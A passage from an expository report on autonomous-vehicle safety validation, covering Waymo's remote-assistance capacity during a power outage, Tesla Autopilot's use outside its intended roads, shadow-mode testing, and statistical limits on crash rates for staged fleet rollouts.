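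Then the power fails, and every car needs confirmation four times per hour of driving. The full fleet would make 3,200 requests an hour, but ten people can answer only 600. The queue grows until only 150 cars are still moving, because 150 cars make 600 requests an hour. The other 650 are stopped at intersections, each waiting about 65 minutes for a reply. Doubling the team to 20 would still leave about 500 cars waiting. Cutting the requests to one per hour of driving, with the original ten people, would leave about 200.

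Waymo's fleet clearly did much better than this, but the measures Waymo chose fit the arithmetic. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. The alert is effectively a limit on the whole fleet, whereas an ODD normally describes the conditions around one car. On 20 December, every car could have been within its own limits while the fleet had more cars than its remote staff could support.

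The power cut also weakened the other parts of the plan. Waymo had begun calling cars back at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. According to SFCTA, the surge that slowed replies to the cars also slowed replies on the hotline for police and fire crews. Stopped cars got in the way of other cars. Smith, who saw robotaxis blocking one another in images from that evening, suggests that untangling them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

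Smith also points out that the remote staff could have done nothing if the outage had taken down every wireless link. Philip Koopman told Reuters that regulators should now require some proof that the cars will cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could combine dark signals, blocked roads and dead phone networks, and an alert for dead traffic signals would cover only a small part of that. Even far fewer stuck cars can take a long time to clear. In the November 2026 flood, one rider spoke to three Waymo specialists, who took half an hour to move her car to the right-hand lane, according to the *San Francisco Chronicle* account that Slashdot quotes.

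### Tesla's Autopilot outside its intended roads

Waymo owns its cars and can change their limits overnight, whereas customers who buy a car with a driver-assistance system decide when to switch it on. Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises, which makes it a Level 2 system on SAE's scale. Tesla states fairly clearly that the steering function, Autosteer, is for controlled-access highways, which have ramps and no cross traffic, except when it works with a separate city-streets feature. For years, the software let drivers use Autosteer on other roads as well.

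The National Transportation Safety Board, which can recommend changes but not order them, raised the problem after a fatal crash in Florida in 2016 on a divided road with occasional intersections. Tesla had warned owners against using Autopilot on such roads, yet the software allowed automated steering there at up to 90 mph, according to BloombergNEF. ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* describes the board's 2017 recommendation that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were built for and provide a way to verify the safeguards. By then Tesla had changed the timing of its hands-off warnings to depend partly on the type of road, which suggests that the car could already distinguish road types well enough to enforce a limit.

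NTSB again listed the ODD among the safety issues in its report on a later crash that killed the driver of a Tesla SUV. It asked NHTSA, which can act on defects, to evaluate whether the ability to use Autopilot outside its intended domain posed an unreasonable risk. NHTSA (2020) reproduces this request in its reply. In October 2021 the board's chair wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla had not responded to the 2017 recommendations, according to PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021).

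Tesla says the driver operates the car, keeps hands on the wheel and intervenes when necessary. On that view, stating a limit is enough because a responsible driver will observe it. NHTSA tested this assumption against 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). The agency set aside 377 of them because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully engaged. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died.

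In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which the agency could make an estimate, an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard for at least five seconds. At 65 mph a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds, slightly more than the 135 metres that the car in the freeway example needed to stop on a dry road. Where NHTSA had data on the drivers' reactions, 82% had not braked or had braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for paying attention. In one fatal crash, in Virginia in July 2023, a Tesla at highway speed hit a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway, where Autosteer was not meant to be used because of the cross traffic.

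NHTSA's published crash counts are broken down by type, not by road, so they don't show how many crashes happened outside the intended domain. The agency also warns that gaps in Tesla's data leave the crash rate uncertain. But the counts still undermine the idea that a supervising driver can enforce the limit. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier among carmakers for combining weak checks on the driver with loose restrictions on where the system would work.

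Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. According to Teslarati, the remedy added checks on drivers who use Autosteer outside controlled-access highways or when approaching traffic signals, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The NTSB had recommended making Autosteer unavailable outside those highways, but the remedy did not do so.

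In April 2024, after 20 crashes involving cars that already had the new software, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists use in unsuitable environments among the matters to examine, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In one NHTSA test with the cabin camera covered, investigators found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update (PropertyCasualty360, *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults*, 2024).

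The query appears to still be open. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled vehicles, nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The query concerns whether the updated software keeps drivers within the limits, which that figure doesn't measure. In March 2026 NHTSA moved a separate investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to the stage that typically precedes a recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. The investigation's concerns include poor visibility and whether the system warns drivers adequately.

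## Running the controller silently beside a trusted one

Operating limits keep a car out of conditions its developers did not design it for, but the developers still need evidence that it drives well within those limits. On public roads, the first evidence usually comes from shadow mode, because a controller with no access to the steering or brakes can't hurt anyone. Shadow mode is also cheap, since it can run in any car that someone is already driving. How much a developer learns depends on the rule for counting disagreements between the controller and the driver, and is limited by a flaw that more miles do not fix.

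### From sensor to review

The silent controller receives the same sensor data as whoever is driving, at the same moment. Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Darmstadt, allows the driver to be either a person or an earlier automated system. The silent controller's commands go to a recorder instead of the *actuators*, the parts that turn the wheels and apply the brakes. The silent software needs its own processor, because sharing one with the live system could slow that system down. The silent controller also needs to know the driver's route. Otherwise it will plan to stay on the freeway when the driver takes an exit, and the log will fill with disagreements about the destination.

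The developer then needs a rule for what counts as a disagreement. One option is to compare control commands, as in the "Shadow System" of *Validation of vehicles with automated features through the detection of behavioral differences* (2023), which captures the human's and the vehicle's commands separately. But two drivers who brake half a second apart issue very different commands during that half second and still end up in nearly the same place. The Darmstadt method compares paths instead. For the freeway car, such a rule might read:

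*Disagreement: within the next 3 seconds, the silent controller's planned position differs from the car's actual position by more than 2 metres along the lane or 0.5 metres across it.*

These margins are invented, and real ones are hard to choose. Tight margins give reviewers too many differences in driving style to check, while loose ones miss early signs of a crash. A fixed margin also treats a two-metre difference the same whether the vehicle is far behind a truck or close to its bumper.

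A second filter can therefore measure danger. *Reduction of Uncertainties for Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Under Parallel Simulations* (Winner, Xiong and Wang, 2021) uses the remaining sideways distance and the inverse of the time to collision. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 30 metres behind a truck and closing at 10 metres per second has 3 seconds. The inverse, 0.33 per second, rises with the danger and falls to zero when the gap stops closing.

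A car can't keep everything its sensors record. It holds the latest data in a *ring buffer*, where new data overwrites the oldest, and saves the seconds before and after a *trigger*, such as a disagreement above the margin. If the sensors produce one gigabyte per second, an hour of driving fills 3.6 terabytes, and ten 30-second clips need only a twelfth of that. But engineers can't later search the discarded 55 minutes for a kind of error they had not thought of.

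The last step is to decide whether the silent controller or the trusted one was right, which is harder than comparing their paths because the sensors may have been wrong. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) describes the Darmstadt method, in which software compares the paths, corrects the record of the surroundings, scores the danger, and saves only the cases that remain. The correction matters because a silent controller that brakes for a pedestrian who was never there has a perception fault, whereas one that brakes too late for a real pedestrian may have a planning fault. Winner and colleagues make the correction after the drive, when later sensor readings can clarify earlier ones. A pedestrian who is clearly visible now must have been nearby a second ago, even if the sensors missed her. This correction greatly reduced the uncertainty about which objects were real.

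### The disagreement rate and its reference

The basic measure is simple:

*disagreement rate = D / E*

Here D is the number of separate disagreements and E is the exposure. D should count episodes rather than sensor frames, because one late braking event can exceed the margin in dozens of consecutive frames.

Suppose the freeway car logs 500 disagreements in 10,000 miles, or 5 per 100 miles. Reviewers judge 400 of them harmless, blame the human for 60 and the software for 40. The rate of software faults is then 0.4 per 100 miles. If those miles included only 250 merges and 10 of the 40 faults happened while merging, the software went wrong in one merge out of 25, which is a much more worrying figure. (How many merges would be enough to trust such a rate is a question of sample size, which the next section takes up.)

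Even after careful review, the 40 faults are a minimum, because the log misses any mistake that the software shares with the human, and learned controllers are likely to share many. A network trained on human driving will pick up human habits, such as following too closely. If the reference is an earlier version of the same software, the two may share sensors and much of their training data, and so miss the same things. The log can also contain many false faults. If a human drives at 70 mph in a 65 mph zone, for example, it will record hours of disagreement with software that obeys the limit.

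The comparison also requires the learned controller and the trusted one to decide independently. If operators in an industrial plant see the software's advice and follow it, their agreement is only weak evidence that the advice was good.

One alternative is to judge the software against a model of a good driver. *Verification and validation*, Cheng Wang's summary of his research, proposes a "careful and competent" driver as the standard. If the automated car crashes where that driver would not, the car is at fault. The bad habits of the person at the wheel then no longer affect the comparison, but the result depends on how quickly the model's designers assume a good driver reacts and how much they assume the driver foresees.

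### Decisions that change nothing

The central flaw of shadow mode is that it is open-loop, so the record can quickly diverge from what would have happened with the controller driving. Suppose the freeway car is following a truck at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second. The silent controller would brake at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds, while the human keeps a steady speed. Had the controller been driving, the car would be 6 metres per second slower and 6 metres further back than the record shows. If both speeds then stayed constant for another five seconds, the difference in position would grow to 36 metres.

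Because the controller's braking command is not carried out, its next input comes from a car still travelling at 29 metres per second close to the truck. The controller is therefore likely to call for braking again, and may keep doing so for as long as the human driver stays that close. An engineer could conclude from the log that the controller brakes persistently for no reason, although two seconds of braking might have been enough. The log also has no information on how the driver behind would have reacted.

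The flaw can also hide faults. Suppose a steering error would point the car 0.2 degrees to the left of its lane. At 65 mph, the car would drift sideways by about 10 centimetres per second. A car in a typical freeway lane has about 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so it would cross the line in under nine seconds unless it corrected itself. But over the three-second window in the rule above, the drift is only 30 centimetres, which is within the margin. Because the human keeps the car centred, every new comparison starts from the middle of the lane, and the log contains no disagreement.

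The log can't show whether the controller would correct itself, because a human driver rarely lets the car drift far enough to test it. The same problem arises when controllers are trained to copy an expert, and *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound on its effect. Suppose a controller makes T decisions during a drive, each scored from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as possible), and ε is its average chance of a mistake in the situations that the expert's own driving produces. The controller's expected total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

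The chance of at least one mistake during the drive is at most Tε. After the first mistake, the car may be in a situation the expert never encountered, where its training doesn't help, and it may make a mistake at each of the remaining decisions, of which there are up to T. Multiplying these two bounds gives T²ε.

With ten decisions a second, a 30-second drive has 300 decisions. If ε is one in 10,000, the worst-case bound is 9. Doubling the drive to one minute quadruples the bound to 36. If the car always recovered within ten decisions of a mistake, the bound would be only about 0.3 for the shorter drive and 0.6 for the longer one. Shadow mode can estimate something like ε, provided the human is a good reference, but it gives little information about recovery, which makes a thirtyfold difference to the bound for the 30-second drive in this example.

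### Simulating forward from the disagreement

A simulation can compute what would have happened next if the silent controller had been in control. Researchers at Darmstadt have developed this approach for cars as *virtual assessment of automation in field operation* (VAAFO), which Wachenfeld and Winner proposed and Wang and Winner worked out in detail. While a human or another system drives the real car, the software under test drives a virtual car in a simulated copy of the surroundings, which the real car's sensors keep updating.

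Once the virtual car's position differs from the real car's, the real car's sensor data no longer match what the virtual car would sense. The real sensors might place the truck 40 metres ahead when it would be 46 metres ahead of a virtual car that had braked. Wang's thesis uses a coordinate transformation to recompute each object's position relative to the virtual car. The method has two key settings, the virtual car's *lifetime* and its *birth cycle*, which are presumably how long each virtual car runs and how often a new one starts from the real car's position. A longer lifetime gives a mistake more time to develop into a crash, but it also lets the virtual car move further from anything the real sensors recorded.

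A geometric correction can shift a truck's recorded position by six metres, but it can't add anything the real car never detected, such as a motorcycle that was hidden behind the truck but would have been visible from further back. The correction is also better suited to software that works with a list of detected objects, because a network that turns camera images directly into steering would need new images from a place where no camera was.

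Other road users are a bigger difficulty. Suppose a second car was following 20 metres behind when the virtual car braked. The second driver had no reason to slow down in the recording, so the second car closes the remaining 14 metres in just over two seconds and hits the back of the virtual car. A real driver would almost certainly have braked. Weber and colleagues describe this kind of false alarm, which reviewers using VAAFO have to remove by hand. They also mention another group's attempt to avoid it by giving the surrounding traffic simple short-term behaviour models.

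Their own proposal, *adaptive replay-to-sim*, starts from a recording of all the traffic in an area, made by a drone for example, and replaces one human-driven car with the software under test. The other cars follow their recorded paths until the software's path differs from the original driver's by more than a threshold, after which behaviour models control them. Engineers can also rewind to a moment before the disagreement and run the scene again with more aggressive traffic. Because the recording doesn't depend on one car's sensors, two different driving systems can face the same scenes. But a drone does not record what the car's sensors would have picked up, so engineers have to simulate the sensors too.

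Wang, Storms and Winner (2022), in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, ran the method during driving and tried it on two simulated cases and one real one. Its triggers found critical situations, and the paper concludes that the method can test automated cars safely and efficiently under real conditions. These Darmstadt results are encouraging evidence that the method works, but three cases are too few to establish what share of dangerous moments it would miss in ordinary traffic.

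*Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, a later study by Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024), applied silent testing to a single component, an algorithm that detects lane markings. (SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality", concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken.) The researchers altered images to provoke errors, and the method's measures flagged the algorithm's failures. In field experiments with pedestrians crossing a road, they ran several virtual cars at once from different starting states, which turned one real crossing into several tests. This helped to uncover unsafe situations nobody had listed, particularly ones in which the system tends to detect objects that aren't there.

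Simulating forward reduces the flaw but doesn't remove it, because the result then depends on the model of other drivers. That dependence is reasonable for a cut-in that resolves within two or three seconds, because the other cars can physically do little in that time. Merging into dense traffic takes longer and depends on whether someone makes room, so the simulated outcome largely reflects how willing the modeller assumed other drivers would be to do so.

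### Whether open-loop scores predict driving

Researchers can check how well offline scores predict driving by measuring both for the same controllers. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla et al., 2018) reports a simulator test that measured how closely networks matched recorded human commands, then how well they drove. Prediction error did not necessarily correlate with driving quality, and two networks with the same error could drive very differently. Choosing better test data and a better error measure improved the correlation considerably, so the problem was partly how researchers had been scoring the networks.

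*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a large set of recorded real driving with a simulator attached. In open-loop tests, the planner that best predicted the human driver's path ignored all other traffic, and its only information about the scene was the centre line of the lane. In closed-loop driving, simple hand-written rules did better than learned planners. The paper concludes that predicting the human's path and driving well are different tasks.

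A raw disagreement rate is a poor measure of the software's safety. Human drivers mostly stay in their lane at a steady speed, so software that just holds its lane and speed will agree with them nearly all the time. The few moments when it matters whether the software has detected other cars hardly affect the average. Counting disagreements per cut-in or per merge helps, and so does scoring each planned path by its danger instead of its distance from the human's path.

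*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao et al., 2025) generates artificial camera images for positions, headings and speeds close to those in recorded drives. It then scores the controller on both the recorded and the artificial images, giving the most weight to the artificial images closest to where the controller would probably have gone. This tests recovery from small errors, which an ordinary log can't do because it contains only the camera views from the path actually driven. Its scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop simulation scores (an R² of 0.8), compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method.

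Both figures are good enough to help a team choose between two versions of its software. But they measure agreement with a simulator, and a score can rank controllers correctly without predicting how often any of them would crash on a road.

### Tesla's shadow mode

Tesla has made the largest claims for silent testing. In October 2016, when it announced new hardware that it said would support full self-driving, Elon Musk told reporters that the software would first run in shadow mode. Tesla would collect statistics on accidents the software would have prevented and those it would have caused.

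Crashes the software would have prevented are easier to count than crashes it would have caused. After a real crash, engineers can work out fairly reliably whether braking a second earlier would have avoided it. The crashes the software would have caused never happened, so to find them engineers have to predict how the surrounding drivers would have responded to something the car never did.

Tesla gave more detail in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which requires annual reports from companies testing automated cars in the state. The letter covered the year to the end of November 2017, and Automotive Testing Technology International printed long passages from it in February 2018. Tesla wrote that features in shadow mode "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls", and that it compared them with its existing Autopilot and with its customers' driving. It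 described a fleet of hundreds of thousands of customer-owned cars and "billions of miles" of driving data. It also reported that it had not tested any car in autonomous mode on California's public roads that year, so it had no *disengagements*, the occasions when a test driver takes over or the system hands back control.

The billions of miles are the weakest part of this account because they measure the driving data Tesla received, not how far any one version of a feature ran silently. The letter doesn't include the threshold for counting a disagreement, the disagreement rate, or how often each side turned out to be right. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the silent running justified giving a feature control. The choice of reference also matters, because where Autopilot was driving, Tesla was comparing its software with its own earlier software.

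According to Ullrich and colleagues, Tesla finds training data with triggers that detect errors in a network's estimates of where nearby objects are and how they are moving. The retrained network must pass an updated set of tests before it returns to shadow mode. This process can greatly improve perception, but it doesn't measure how often the car would have made a dangerous decision. A network can correctly estimate the position and speed of a crossing truck while the path-planning software still fails to yield.

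### Shadow driving is a different test

Some critics use a similar name for nearly the opposite arrangement. DeKort (2019), in *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!*, uses "shadow driving" for public-road tests in which the system drives while a person in the driver's seat, hands off the wheel, watches for mistakes. This is testing with a safety driver, the phase that followed shadow mode in the freeway example.

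DeKort objects that supervised road testing depends on a human observer reacting fast enough to prevent harm, and calls it a myth that such testing is the best or only way to develop an autonomous car. He would rely instead on simulation, systems engineering and a planned matrix of scenarios. Crashes involving Autopilot drivers who seemed attentive suggest that his concern about reaction times is serious. But supervised testing shows how the system's decisions affect real traffic, which neither shadow mode nor a simulated driver model can do. A developer who skipped this phase would first see how other people react to its car when nobody was on board to intervene.

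When a safety driver takes over during a test, the automated system stops driving, so the log doesn't show whether it would have coped without help. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), a platform that mixes real and simulated traffic, addresses this in much the same way as the Darmstadt researchers. It passes the scene at the takeover to a traffic simulator, which continues the surrounding traffic while the automated system drives on virtually. Developers then lose less evidence when a cautious safety driver takes over early, though the result again depends on how realistically the simulated traffic behaves.

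## How much experience justifies the next step

After silent and supervised testing, a developer must decide whether the recorded miles justify adding cars or moving to harder roads. The record usually contains few or no serious accidents. Simple statistics can still give an upper limit on the rate of such accidents, but that limit is often much higher than the mileage suggests.

### The rule of three

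Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash, and every mile carries the same small chance *p* of one. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when *p* is small. If *p* were high enough to push this chance below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so statisticians put the limit there:

*e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n*

The *rule of three* puts the 95% upper limit on the crash rate at about 3/*n* per mile after *n* miles without a crash. A million crash-free miles therefore give a limit of about three crashes per million miles. The true rate may be far lower, but those miles alone aren't enough evidence to show it.

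*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to road deaths. The US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it does no worse. A hundred driverless cars running day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover it, and a single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Injuries are more frequent, at 77 per 100 million miles in police reports, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet does no worse on injuries.

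Measuring a rate takes far longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

The same arithmetic applies to the merges in the previous section, where the silent software went wrong in 10 out of 250. The failure rate is 4%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 7%. This is enough to show that the software has a problem, but not to tell whether a slightly different version is better. Measuring a 4% rate to within 20% would take about 2,400 merges. To show that a repaired version fails less than once in 1,000 merges, the developer would need 3,000 merges without a fault, or about 120,000 miles of driving if merges were as frequent as before.

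### Harm in the next stage

The expected harm in a rollout stage is the accident rate multiplied by the exposure. Suppose a company runs 10 driverless cars in the first year, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third, and each car drives 50,000 miles a year. Waymo uses a benchmark of 0.21 fatal or serious-injury crashes per million miles for human drivers on streets like those where its cars drive. The table shows the number of crashes expected each year at that rate.

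| Fleet | Miles in the year | Upper limit after a clean year, per million miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of a clean year at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cars | 0.5 million | 6 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 cars | 5 million | 0.6 | 1 | 35% |
| 1,000 cars | 50 million | 0.06 | 10.5 | 0.003% |

The first year provides almost no evidence about serious crashes, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none nine times in ten. The record is also compatible with a rate of 6 per million miles, at which the 100 cars would have 30 serious crashes in the second year. This figure is the same for any fleet size if the next stage covers ten times the miles of the clean record. After n clean miles, the upper limit on the rate is 3/n, which gives 3/n × 10n = 30 events.

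A sensible operator would stop before the thirtieth crash. At 6 serious crashes per million miles, a fleet of 100 cars would have one about every 12 days, while a company that had jumped straight from 10 cars to 1,000 would have one about every 29 hours. If it takes a week to find the cause and ground the fleet, the smaller fleet would have on average 0.6 further crashes in that time and the larger one almost six.

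### A good average can hide bad freeways

Suppose the company reaches 100 million miles without a serious crash, 2 million of them on freeways. The upper limit on its overall serious-crash rate is then 0.03 per million miles, one-seventh of the human benchmark. But the limit for freeways alone is 1.5 per million miles, which is fifty times the overall limit and about seven times the human benchmark for city streets.

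Both limits are correct. A fleet that drives 2% of its miles on freeways, with 1.5 serious crashes per million miles there and almost none elsewhere, would average 0.03 per million miles overall. If the company moved a fifth of its driving onto freeways, the average could rise to 0.3, ten times the limit it had quoted, without any change to the software.

Dividing the record further weakens the limits again. If one freeway mile in a hundred runs through roadworks, the company has 20,000 such miles and a limit of 150 per million. Some slice of the record will always have too few miles to support a strong limit, so the company has to use engineering judgement to decide which slices matter, based on where its software might behave differently. More miles in easy conditions don't replace that judgement.

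### Counting what the developer already knows

The rule of three leaves out what the developer knew before the first mile. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* describes the resulting circular problem, in which only large-scale deployment can settle how safe the car is, but the uncertainty is too great to justify such deployment.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is one way to count the other evidence. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the assessor specifies a full probability distribution for the accident rate before the test and updates it with the results. Nobody can defend every detail of such a distribution, so the conservative method requires only one or two facts about it and assumes the worst about the rest. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended the method and applied it to driverless cars. In one result from this work, cited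 by Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who is already 90% sure the cars are a hundred times safer than the human average needs only 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% sure they are at least as safe as that average.

The result depends mostly on the assessor's initial 90% confidence. The odds in the cars' favour start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so the miles without a death only have to roughly double them. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the assessor's belief falls on cars slightly worse than the human average, because those are the hardest bad cars to detect. Such cars would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death. Multiplying the 10% by 0.47 reduces it to 4.7%, and 90 to 4.7 is about 19 to 1.

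A small doubt about a claim can also affect the overall failure probability more than the claimed figure does. Strigini (2025), in workshop slides, gives the example of a system claimed to have a failure probability of one in ten million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the claim is wrong and the true probability is one in a hundred, the overall probability is 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in a thousand, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Safe operation then lowers the overall probability by making the bad case less likely.

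### Bootstrapping the next stage

The confidence bootstrapping of Bishop and colleagues puts a number on the chance that the fleet gets through its next stage without an accident. Let *P* be the probability, judged before any operation, that the system has no fault that could cause one. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the miles driven so far. If the next stage is *k* times as long as the record, Bayes' theorem gives:

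*chance of a clean next stage = [P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x]*

The chance *x* that a faulty controller would have completed the record without an accident is unknown, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest chance of an accident-free next stage. If the prior probability *P* that the controller has no fault is 90% and the next stage is five times as long as the record, that value is 0.69, and the chance of an accident-free stage is 94%. Such a fault would probably have stayed hidden so far, but it would have an 84% chance of causing an accident in the next stage.

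The formula depends only on the ratio of the next stage's mileage to the clean mileage so far. A thousand clean miles support the next five thousand as well as a million support the next five million. For 95% confidence in a stage as long as the whole record, the developer needs a *P* of 82%. The tenfold step from 10 cars to 100 needs 93%, and a hundredfold step needs 95%, where the clean record adds almost nothing. Bishop and colleagues say that confidence in a very long future has to come mostly from what the developer knew beforehand.

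They consider a high *P* implausible for cars on public roads, so they suppose instead that a developer is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that a trial will be free of accidents. Each stage can then include up to three times as much driving as all the stages before it. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. Those 13 car-months support 39 more, or 4.3 months of driving for nine cars. This threefold rule is an approximation that holds only for about the first 100 car-months, if each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month.

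Growing the fleet uses up this allowance quickly. In another of their examples, five vehicles run on a restricted site for two years without an accident. Those 120 vehicle-months are enough to support 600 more, which would last the same five vehicles ten years. If a factory adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last ten months. Adding three a month for the first year stretches that to about 15 months, giving the operator more time to learn from each group of vehicles before the allowance runs out.

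The method's weak point is the starting probability. Assessors must state it explicitly, but Bishop and colleagues treat the question of how much confidence the earlier tests should create as a separate problem. Two assessors with the same test reports could reasonably choose 60% and 90%, and the method would then allow them very different fleet sizes.

### When deployment breaks the assumptions

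Bootstrapping and RAND's figure of 275 million miles both depend on an unchanged system and pattern of use, as Strigini points out in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Almost every step of a rollout changes the pattern of use by adding a city, a season or a type of road. Software updates, which a later section covers, raise the same problem. The formula also assumes that accidents on different trips are independent.

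A small fleet can't sample all the conditions that a large one will meet. Bishop and colleagues note, for example, that one test car cannot visit every region where the future fleet will drive. A fleet's miles are also not always independent. If fifty cars pass the same closed lane in one evening, they have all met the same arrangement of cones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops conservative estimates for tests that may be related in this way. It also sets a minimum above zero for the failure probability of driverless cars, because such cars have already caused deaths.

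Under the basic method, a single accident also destroys all the confidence built up so far, which is reasonable early on but not indefinitely. A car that meets a target of one accident per 100 million kilometres still has a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million, and a 50% chance by 70 million. After an accident in that period, the regulator can't easily tell whether the car meets the target and was unlucky, or falls short of it and had been lucky until then. Bishop and colleagues leave this period to future work.

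Evidence from old conditions keeps some of its value in new ones. In the example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, the 1,000 scenarios from the old domain are worth about 120 in the new one, even assuming 90% confidence that the new domain is at least as safe. The extensions for changing vehicles listed in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) also need a reason to believe that the change was an improvement.

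### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers. The latest edition covers 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same areas, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo weights these figures towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human count of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that NHTSA estimates go unreported to the police.

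| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | 95% interval for Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 0.002 to 0.03 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 0.58 to 0.78 |

Waymo calculates its intervals with an exact Poisson method. The last column applies the same method to the crash counts implied by the published figures, about 3, 80 and 183. All three intervals are far below the human rate, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, though the serious-injury figure depends on only about three crashes.

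Waymo's advantage over the benchmark varies by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (15 against 404), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 against 169). Those 88 make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, to match police databases. The Waymo that stopped in the November 2026 flood and made other drivers swerve into deeper water would therefore not be counted unless it was hit, and neither would the cars that blocked firefighters during the San Francisco power cut. Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million, so more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026.

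Waymo's methods come from its own peer-reviewed papers. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police reports. According to the paper on liability pricing, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

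### Independent checks and criticism

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, published its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the researchers took 736 crashes of automated cars on public roads from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a human driver would probably have reported to the police. That left 89 Waymo crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* puts the driverless rate at 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

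The institute had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and Waymo's page quotes the institute's chief research officer under a heading about research partners. But the institute worked from federal crash reports, and its researchers decided for themselves which crashes to include. If they had wrongly excluded as many driverless crashes as they kept, Waymo's rate would double to 2.56 and still be 37% below the human rate.

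For 64 crashes in 50 million miles, the 95% interval is about 1.0 to 1.6 per million, far below the human rate of 4.06. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that 89 crashes and 50 million miles are too few to compare with some 24 million crashes and 222 billion miles by human drivers. The objection is mostly mistaken, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, and a smaller human sample would hardly change the comparison. It does apply to Austin, where Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate but the sample was small, as IIHS cautioned.

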